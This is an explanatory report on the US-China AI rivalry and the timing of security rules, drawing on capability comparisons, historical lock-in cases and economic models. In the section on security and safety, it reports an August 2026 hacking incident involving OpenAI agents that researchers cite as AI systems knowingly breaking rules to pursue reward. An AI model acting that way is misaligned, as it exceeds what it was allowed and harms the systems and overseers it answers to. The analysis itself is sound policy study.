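# Competition for AI leadership and the timing of security rules

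## What are the United States and China competing for in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, translating a contract or finding a flaw in a web browser. The United States and China have the two strongest AI industries, and both governments treat the technology as a source of wealth and military power. Both also fear what it could do in hostile hands, so they have to decide when to write security rules for it. A government can act while the technology is still spreading and before anyone understands its dangers well, or it can wait for better evidence and accept having to retrofit security measures to a technology already in wide use. Rivalry affects this choice because any rule that slows a country's own companies may seem to help its rival.

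### Who is ahead, and by which measure

AI leadership means being ahead of other states in AI. Analysts variously measure it by the ability of a country's best models, its computing power ("compute"), how many people and firms use its AI, what it sells or gives away abroad, and its influence over technical standards. No country leads on all of these measures.

Most of the public argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. In spring 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight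 months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 6% in June, 9% in May, and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

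Two models can have similar scores even when one is many months behind the other. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month, scored 152.0, a difference of 5%. But OpenAI's o4-mini had already reached 144.9 in April, so the 5% gap corresponded to a lag of more than seven months. The percentage also depends on where the scale happens to start. A headline about a record-low percentage gap can be accurate even if the lag in months has hardly changed.

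The strongest challenge to the idea of a steady Chinese lag came on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic when the evaluator Arena compared models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the supposed lag of six to eight months no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked K3 third in the world that month. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models.

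Government testers were less impressed than Arena's users. The most detailed results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave K3 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 could not use any of them to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so with 20. The study covered only cyber skills, on a small set of tests, so it cannot settle how capable K3 is overall. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary on the release, adds that K3's preliminary and unofficial score on the Epoch index lies exactly on the existing trend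 line for Chinese models. K3 was probably a strong model that fit the existing trend and was very good at some kinds of coding.

Recent estimates and reported delays suggest that the United States leads China in frontier AI capability in late 2026 by roughly four to nine months, and that the gap may be widening again after narrowing in the first half of the year. In July the British institute found recent open models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. The headline estimate in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) is a lag of up to nine months. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai, one of Moonshot's main rivals, missed its November date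 for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. The estimates of the lag compare only models that the public can use, and nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for the models they hold back.

The United States has a much larger advantage in compute. No reliable national totals are public, but Epoch AI estimates the number of operations used to train individual models. It puts xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from that November, at 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly an eightieth as much. The Chinese model nevertheless scored higher on Epoch's index, 145 to 139. It came out nine months later and could draw on other developers' progress in that time. Training compute also excludes, among other things, the computing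 a firm uses for experiments and for serving customers. Still, a large lead in compute does not produce an equally large lead in capability.

Which country leads in adoption depends on whether one counts downloads or use. Chinese companies publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. These are the most-downloaded open models in the world, according to *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, an essay with figures from about the end of 2025. The same essay puts Chinese models at only 19% of use on OpenRouter, a service popular with developers, and probably well under 10% of use through browsers and phones worldwide. The trend since then has favoured China. In July, Fortune (2026) described Chinese models as competitive on capability and far cheaper. A report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a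 Washington think tank, found them up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American models on OpenRouter and entering manufacturing, energy and carmaking, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

American firms export advanced chips and paid access to closed models, and Washington restricts some of those sales. China's most visible AI export is open models, which are free to download and earn little directly but can make foreign firms dependent on Chinese technology. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* argues that open models such as DeepSeek-R1 serve China's interests by shaping technical standards and reducing reliance on American technology. Influence over standards is the hardest measure to quantify, but one piece of evidence is that Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, thinks Chinese ones have become a de facto standard among American start-ups.

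Each country also leads on some broader measures. In Stanford's index, the United States leads in notable models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment, with $285.9 billion, while China leads in research publications and robots. Politicians in either country can therefore use accurate figures to claim that it is winning or falling behind. Which measure they choose matters for policy because a rule that protects one lead can weaken another. Limits on chip sales protect an advantage in compute but reduce exports somewhat, and a ban on publishing model weights would protect capability but leave the open-model market to China.

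### Four kinds of security rule

Security-focused governance means rules that protect AI from theft, sabotage and misuse, keep a rival from using it to gain an advantage, or lower the chance that it causes a crisis between states.

Some of these rules protect the models themselves. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief who copies the file has the model. A saboteur could tamper with the training data or the machines. Distillation is a slower way to take a model's abilities without touching the file. Developers train one model on the answers of a more capable one. American officials accuse Chinese firms of doing this on an industrial scale, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So far the defence has come largely from the companies.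 Improved safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed to GLM-5.5's delay, according to a source cited in The Business Times.

A government can also deny technology to a rival, usually through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring a technology to named countries, users or uses. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres outside China. Before the rule took effect, those companies could use chips they were barred from importing by renting them abroad.

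Testing before release is instead meant to find out what a model can do for an attacker while there is still time to act. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Neither institute has authority over a Beijing company, so the test could warn defenders but could not delay the release. The CNAS report recommends that the US government routinely carry out a similar security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model launch. Timing matters a great deal with open weights because no one can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. UK AISI calls the resulting danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

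States can also agree on limits with one another. Several have given assurances that they will not let AI make nuclear launch decisions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep that commitment, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions as a precedent. A more modest arrangement is an incident channel, which governments agree to use to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

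### Security and safety

People in the field usually distinguish security from safety. Security concerns hostile actors, such as thieves, saboteurs, foreign intelligence services and criminals who want help with a cyberattack. Safety concerns harm that nobody intends, from ordinary accidents to loss of control, in which an AI system's makers cannot stop it from pursuing aims they did not choose.

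Governments disagree about what AI security covers. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, shares the worry about hacking and named Claude and GPT as examples. But in an article that ABC News summarised in September, he also listed dangers to China's political and ideological security, such as deepfakes that spread "political rumors". An agreement between the United States and China on "AI security" could therefore mean quite different things to each.

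In practice, safety and security overlap. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests helps protect against both criminals and careless users. An adversary can manipulate a system that looks safe into acting as a weapon, and an AI system that its developers fail to control can break into other computer systems. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations from August 2026 into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that current AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A company needs much the same defences against a misbehaving agent, which is a safety problem, as against an outside attacker, which is a security problem.

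The two aims can also conflict. Secrecy protects a model from theft, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it makes public debate about AI's dangers harder. Rivalry also discourages the United States and China from working together on safety research.

### Is it a race?

American politicians mostly talk as if the competition were a race. The Trump administration's plan of July 2025, which contains more than 90 federal actions, was titled "Winning the AI Race", and the president has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

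There is a serious argument that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could gain a decisive advantage. Once AI can do AI research, the argument goes, each generation of systems would help build the next, and progress would speed up until a small lead became a large one. If the leader reached superintelligence while its rival was still some way behind, it could use that AI to locate the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The rival's nuclear deterrent would then no longer protect it. If this is right, a seven-month lead might decide who holds power for generations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety, and could then set the terms of an international safety regime.

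Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erode any lead. Even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and manufacturing before they change a military balance. Rendall and colleagues, who review these disputes, add that Aschenbrenner assumed China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead. The importance of a lead depends heavily on how fast AI would improve itself, which no one knows. A lag of four to nine months is a commercial nuisance if improvement is slow, but could be an enormous disadvantage if it is very fast.

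Scott makes the simpler objection that a race needs a finish line. The contest to reach the moon had a clear one, but AI develops continuously, and even AGI has no agreed definition. Kimi K3's fall from third place to ninth in two months fits this description of continuous development.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. Scholars generally reserve that term for rivals who build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI was then too small a share of defence budgets to qualify. Scharre also stressed that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. He still feared a race to the bottom, which can happen without a surge in military spending. In such a race, each competitor lowers its safeguards because it fears that others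 will, and armed forces put systems into service before testing them properly.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, goes further, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Rendall and colleagues, some of these actors believe the story, and others may exaggerate the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation and public money. A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, so the story still has to be checked against what China is doing.

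Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress" because of Beijing's policy priorities and constraints on their industry. This fits the figures above, where China does best in price, open models and robots. Bloomberg Intelligence also describes Chinese firms as taking a leaner path than American laboratories, which have plenty of chips. On this view, the two countries are competing, but partly for different things.

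The evidence that Beijing seeks superintelligence is thin. Its leaders say they want faster AI development, technological self-reliance, control of the risks, and a global framework for governing AI. Rendall and colleagues find that neither country is applying the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they see no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Publishing the weights of its best models would not fit a secret effort to do so. Washington has also acted inconsistently with such a race by allowing Nvidia to sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

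China's behaviour under export controls is weak evidence of what it would do without them, because a country that cannot get enough chips will stress efficiency and cheap applications whether or not it wants to race. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies are also scaling up when they can. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion. Private ambitions are not state policy, but Beijing could adopt them quickly. It would most likely do so because of what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues warn that Chinese leaders may feel compelled to sprint if they come to believe that the United States is sprinting for a decisive advantage.

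## Why might security rules work better early than late?

Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow its own companies when the other may be about to speed up, so anyone who proposes a security rule now has to explain why it cannot wait. The usual explanation has four premises: early choices of suppliers, designs and standards persist; changing them later costs more than choosing well at the start; rivals can exploit a weakness for as long as it stays open; and people already know enough to write a rule that would do some good.

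The argument for early rules holds only if all four conditions are met. If early choices don't last, or are cheap to fix later, a government loses little by waiting. If rivals can't exploit the weakness, waiting costs no more than the repair. And if nobody knows what to guard against, an early rule costs money without improving security.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The last premise is in tension with the first two, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can still control it, but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (full passage quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

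*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and why the technology is hard to control later. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products and come to depend on it. By then, companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping it as it is, and they resist control. Part of the difficulty of acting late is therefore political. Engineers may know exactly how to fix a fault and still be unable to get the fix adopted.

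Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. When nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options alive. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He thought competition, including between states, made things worse because rivals put all their effort into perfecting the same design and stop looking for alternatives.

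The dilemma gives a reason to regret acting either early or late, so it does not by itself favour early rules. Collingridge recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and this advice applies to laws as well as to technologies.

### Why early choices last

Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events, including small or accidental ones. In a 1985 article, Paul David gave the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Typists learned the layout most machines had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use. After a few years, switching to a better layout would have meant replacing machines and retraining typists.

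Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market can become locked in to one design even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Suppose that half of all buyers prefer design A by 10 points and the other half prefer design B by 10 points. Each past sale of a design adds 1 point to its value for the next buyer, because there is more experience with it and more equipment that fits. The buyers arrive in random order. While sales are roughly level, each buyer picks the design they prefer. But once A is more than 10 sales ahead, even the buyers who prefer B do better with A, and every later sale goes to A. In this model one design is certain to take over eventually, but chance decides which, and it may not be the one that would have served buyers better in the long run. This suggests that a small push at the start can change which design wins, when even a large push later cannot.

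Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that the evidence that a much better keyboard existed was poor. They also argued that a bad standard should survive only where its disadvantages are small or switching is expensive, because somebody can profit by organising any switch that is worth more than it costs. This is a good reason to doubt stories of lock-in among consumer products, but it applies less well to security, because the buyer of an insecure product often does not bear the damage and so has little reason to pay for a switch.

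The historian Thomas Hughes included people and institutions in his account of "technological momentum", in which society shapes a technology while it is young and the technology increasingly shapes society as it matures. In a 1969 article he followed German chemical engineers who had mastered hydrogenation, a way of combining hydrogen with other substances under high pressure. They used it to make ammonia, then methanol, then petrol from coal. Each success left their company with skilled staff and costly plant that needed new work, which gave it a reason to continue. By 1933 IG Farben was looking to Hitler's government to support its synthetic petrol. Momentum is weaker than lock-in because a determined government can still change course, but it has to act against people who know more about the technology than it does.

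### How light water won

The adoption of light-water reactors for nuclear power is a well-studied example of an early choice, made hurriedly under pressure from a rival, that outlasted the reasons for it. These reactors use ordinary water both to carry off heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas, liquid sodium or heavy water. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Light water took the market instead, and *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces this largely to the United States Navy.

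The Navy wanted a reactor that would fit inside a submarine and be ready soon, and it tried two designs. The *Nautilus*, with a light-water reactor, went to sea in 1955. The *Seawolf* had a sodium-cooled reactor that leaked, and the Navy replaced it with a light-water reactor. Neither test had much to do with which design would be cheapest or safest for supplying electricity to cities.

The Cold War then led the United States to use the naval design for civilian power. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier and turned the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, under the same admiral, Hyman Rickover. The Soviet Union had just tested a thermonuclear device, and Britain was building a gas-cooled station. American officials wanted a working plant to show to allies, and light water was the design they could build quickly.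 Shippingport opened in 1957. The United States later offered European countries enriched uranium and cheap credit for light-water plants, and from 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete stations at fixed prices, losing money on them to build a market.

Light water reactors followed Arthur's model, with a navy paying for the first sales. Engineers learned more about light water from each plant, which made the next order less of a risk for the buyer. Cowan argues that light water was already entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market. France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors for light water in 1969.

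The choice affected safety. A light-water reactor needs cooling for a long time after it shuts down, and its fuel can melt if the water is lost. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on the design kept engineers from developing a safer kind of reactor even after severe accidents. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), an essay that links the case to Hughes's idea of momentum, holds that light water blocked safer and cheaper alternatives.

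Cowan's explanation of why light water won is better supported than the claim that a better design lost. That claim is hard to prove because no alternative ever received comparable investment, so nobody knows how one would have performed after hundreds of plants. Some of the alternatives also had poor records. Fort St. Vrain, an American gas-cooled station with an advanced design, spent much of its short life out of service, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was graphite-moderated.

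On the timing of AI rules, the case supports the first two premises but raises a problem for the fourth. Early decisions persisted and became expensive to reverse. But a government made the early decision, with little operating experience and partly to get ahead of a rival. An American government that hurried to impose a single security design on AI could repeat what the Navy did. Paying for several designs to reach the market together would have been more useful in the 1950s.

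### How far the premises hold for AI

AI models do not last nearly as long as the infrastructure and standards around them. Kimi K3 fell six places in two months, and a business that rents a model over the internet can often replace it with a competitor's by changing a little code, so a poor choice of model tends to get corrected. Data centres have most of the features Collingridge warned about, including heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and their operators expect to use them for many years. Shared formats for connecting AI agents to other programs, and software written for one maker's chips, can also outlive many generations of models. The first premise is therefore strong for buildings, chips and standards, but weak for any particular model.

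The difficulty of a late change depends mostly on who holds copies of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard overnight for every customer, but once it has published the weights, it cannot add one to the copies that others have made. Physical security falls in between, because an operator can fit better locks and screen its staff later but may have to replace the chips if the weakness is in them. The best-known expensive retrofit was in telecoms, where several Western governments ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from networks that already depended on it.

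The premise about rivals has some recent support. Chinese companies keep whatever they learned or trained on chips rented abroad before the American rule of 19 November. A thief also keeps a stolen model, but it loses value as newer models surpass it. If Chinese models trail American ones by four to nine months, a thief who copies today's best American model gains roughly that much time, which is valuable but temporary. Sabotage could do longer-lasting damage because developers reuse data and code from one model to the next. The premise is also difficult to check because a competent spy leaves little evidence. A government may not learn for years, if ever, how much damage occurred before its rules took effect.

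Of the premises, the fourth depends most on the type of rule. Rules about who may copy the weights, how a company screens its staff and when it must report a break-in need no forecast of what AI will be able to do, because protecting a file from thieves is an old problem. Rules that single out dangerous models do need such a forecast, and early attempts have aged badly. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have covered xAI's Grok 3 but missed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that scored higher on Epoch AI's index. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. A permanent law with that threshold would now cover many ordinary models.

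### The case for waiting

People who want to wait can accept that late repairs are expensive and still think that a government which acts now will probably repair the wrong thing. The expense of late repairs even supports their case, because rules adopted early are also hard to change later. Companies design products around a rule, compliance firms sell advice on it, and the firms that can afford to comply come to like the protection it gives them from smaller competitors. *Radical Optionality*, a paper by Winter and Bullock on governing AI that could transform the economy, counts locking in poorly designed rules among the main dangers of acting too early, along with stifling innovation. Winter and Bullock think the danger of acting too late is just as real.

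There is evidence that even the prospect of regulation can slow invention. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting in medical implants fell by 35% after the law seemed likely to extend liability to more companies. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites this as a warning for AI. The 35% figure can't be applied directly to AI, because the two industries are very different and fewer patents need not mean fewer useful products. But the finding makes it harder to assume that an early rule would protect against harm without slowing invention.

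A government that waits to set rules can still make companies pay for damage after it happens, which gives them a reason to be careful without telling them how. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability after the fact does better than advance restrictions in many of the situations he models. But liability does not deal well with some security harms. A foreign intelligence service will not appear in court, a small company cannot pay for a very large disaster, and the victim of a theft of model weights may be the public at large. Liability works best for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace, while the security threats that worry governments most are often large or hard to trace.

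The strongest argument for waiting is that it may be the only way to find out what the rule should contain. The strength of this argument depends on how people learn about a technology's dangers, and economists who make different assumptions about that learning have reached opposite conclusions.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT, makes the best-known argument for going slowly. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may have a widespread harmful use that nobody has yet discovered. If that disaster happens, it does damage in every sector using the technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable.

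A sector should switch when its immediate gain is larger than its expected loss from getting stuck. In the model, that expected loss is μ × λ × η × K, where μ is the current probability that a disaster is on its way, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and K is the value of everything the sector would then lose. Society learns just from time passing. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so one sector after another finds it worthwhile to switch, starting with those that have the least to lose.

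Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for illustration, a 20% probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives if it is coming, a 50% chance of getting stuck, and damages between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the probability of disaster is still about 8% after 20 years without one. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

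When a technology could do great damage, a better version of it should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that its damages grow along with its abilities. The second is that when output is growing fast, a few years' delay reduces total future output only a little, while an irreversible disaster reduces it a great deal. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth calls for faster adoption, although some delay may still be worthwhile.

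Private firms switch too early in this model because they ignore part of the harm to others. Taxes designed for each sector could correct that, but a government would need to know a lot about each sector to set them. A cruder policy that also helps is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others choose freely. According to the paper's conclusion, however, faster adoption can become the better policy if rules can prevent misuse. An effective early security rule could then speed up the spread of AI, unlike a general slowdown.

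Gans changes one assumption, so that in his model society learns about harm only by using the technology. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period and chooses again in the second. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so without any adoption the planner learns nothing by waiting.

Suppose, for example, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the damage is 4 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If the probability is 35%, full adoption in the first period loses 0.4 on average. But it reveals whether AI is harmful, and the 65% chance that it is safe gives an expected second-period benefit worth about 0.59. Because this exceeds the early loss, the planner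 should adopt fully at once. The same holds for any probability of harm up to about 39%.

This works because the planner can stop using AI if it turns out to be harmful. Gans finds a more mixed result when adoption cannot be reversed. A planner already inclined to adopt should hold back somewhat, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, but a pessimistic planner who would otherwise have rejected AI may do best to adopt a little in order to learn. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025), the published version, keeps the central conclusion that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, more so if adoption is reversible.

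So the two sides disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from, rather than how dangerous AI is, and Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn. For security, each side is right about part of the problem. Testers can measure some dangers without waiting for wide use, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3's hacking skills. But they could not have measured how criminals would combine the model with other tools, or what would happen when thousands of companies gave similar agents access to their systems. Gans notes that laboratory tests do poorly when AI interacts with human behaviour, and attackers change their behaviour on purpose.

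*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) builds on earlier models by combining two kinds of learning. The regulator learns as time passes and also as a firm scales the technology up. The firm cannot undo its expansion. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. The regulator caps how far the firm may expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm faces no penalty and may expand as slowly as it likes.

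Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it likes risk. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The second result matters because a promise to tighten or relax a rule has little credibility if the government will want to break it. A government can use the model to choose the form of an early rule, but not to decide where to put the cap or how to enforce it.

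Their own judgement of past timing supports waiting. In June 2026, they judged the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The August investigations into the hacking incident at Hugging Face have since cast some doubt on the claim about harm, but the point about learning still holds.

None of the three models includes a rival country. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can wait decades without being overtaken, so waiting looks less harmful in their model than it would be for the United States or China. But if Chinese hospitals or American banks adopt AI agents first, the other country can see what goes wrong without taking the same risks. Rivalry could therefore increase both the harm from moving slowly and what the slower country learns. Which effect is larger depends on how much each side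 discloses about its accidents.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how these disagreements affect a decision. Suppose an early rule costs 10, while waiting costs 50 in late retrofits and interim damage, but only if the threat proves real. If p is the probability of that, waiting costs 50p on average, so acting early is cheaper when p is above 0.2. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

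| Assumptions | Average cost of acting early | Average cost of waiting | Acting early is cheaper if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early rule works | 10 | 50p | 0.2 |
| Half of early rules miss, and the retrofit is still needed | 10 + 25p | 50p | 0.4 |
| Half miss, and acting early also costs 5 in lost lead | 15 + 25p | 50p | 0.6 |
| The same, but a rival's use of the delay doubles the late cost | 15 + 50p | 100p | 0.3 |
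| A cheap rule that costs 2; half miss, and no lead is lost | 2 + 25p | 50p | 0.08 |

Two officials who both think the threat is as likely as not could disagree about acting early because one trusts the drafters of the rule more. Both should act early if the rule always works, but wait if it fails half the time and reduces the country's lead.

Rivalry increases the losses from acting early, because a lead may be lost, and from delay, because someone is ready to exploit the weakness. In public debate, companies that oppose a rule tend to mention the first effect and security officials the second. In the table, the second effect is strong enough to lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, but only because the loss from acting late was assumed to double.

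The example leaves out a middle course, in which a government waits a year, watches for warning signs, and acts before serious damage occurs. The cost of waiting is well below 50 if those signs come early enough, but it may be far above 50 if the first sign of trouble is the disaster itself or if the harm can't be undone. Nobody can measure p, either. An official who can only estimate that p is between 0.1 and 0.7 can't tell whether the expensive rules in the table are worth adopting, but can tell whether the cheap rule is.

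### Rules that suit early action

The best candidates for early action are therefore rules that impose little burden and that a government can easily withdraw. One example is a duty to report thefts of model weights and serious AI incidents. It requires no theory of which models are dangerous, it produces information that later rules will need, and a government can end it with little disruption. Short security tests before release are similar. A company that must briefly delay publishing a powerful model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot retract them once they are out. The company does lose some time in a fast market, and the delay would do little about models from countries that don't impose one.

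Basic protection of model weights also passes. Strong access controls cost more than a reporting duty, and a company may not recover the money if the threat proves small. But the rule is unlikely to protect the wrong thing, because thieves will want the best models whatever those models turn out to do. Officials can make the rule more likely to work by specifying the result they want, such as keeping out a well-funded criminal group, and leaving the design to the company, since the Navy's reactor shows the risk of having a government pick the design.

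Winter and Bullock want governments to build their own capacity to govern AI first, which they consider justified for optimists and pessimists alike. A team that can test models is useful if AI proves dangerous, and if it doesn't, the team can say so with some authority. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes the other side of the timing debate but recommends something similar. He rejects a pause and asks for more small-scale experiments, to find harms while they can still be limited. For example, a hospital or a tax office could try an AI agent in one department, with a way to switch it off, before the whole organisation depends on it.

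Governments should be slower to adopt measures that they cannot reverse, such as requiring one technical standard across an industry or cutting a rival off from a technology. The rival may build its own supply, in which case it will not return as a customer when the ban ends. Such measures may still be right, but they need better evidence than a reporting duty does. Even a rule that costs little can become hard to remove once officials and compliance firms depend on it for their work, which is a good reason to write an expiry date into the law at the start.

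## What happened when earlier technologies got security rules late, or early?

The example above assumed that acting late costs five times as much as an early rule. That ratio was invented, and real ones are scarce because no country can introduce the same technology twice, once with an early rule and once without. There are only a few historical cases, all imperfect, including some where governments and engineers caused harm by acting late and others where the US government caused harm by acting quickly or broadly.

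### Huawei and ZTE in American networks

In October 2012 the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives urged American companies not to buy network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, because Beijing might use it to spy on traffic or shut networks down. The biggest carriers mostly kept Huawei out of their main networks, in some cases after officials privately discouraged them from using it. Many small rural carriers bought Chinese equipment anyway because it was cheap and no law forbade it.

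In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, to pay smaller carriers to remove, destroy and replace the equipment, a job the industry calls "rip and replace". Carriers told the FCC that year that they would need about $1.8 billion, and Congress appropriated $1.9 billion. After the carriers filed detailed applications, the FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The programme then ran for more than two years with less than two-fifths of the money it needed. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

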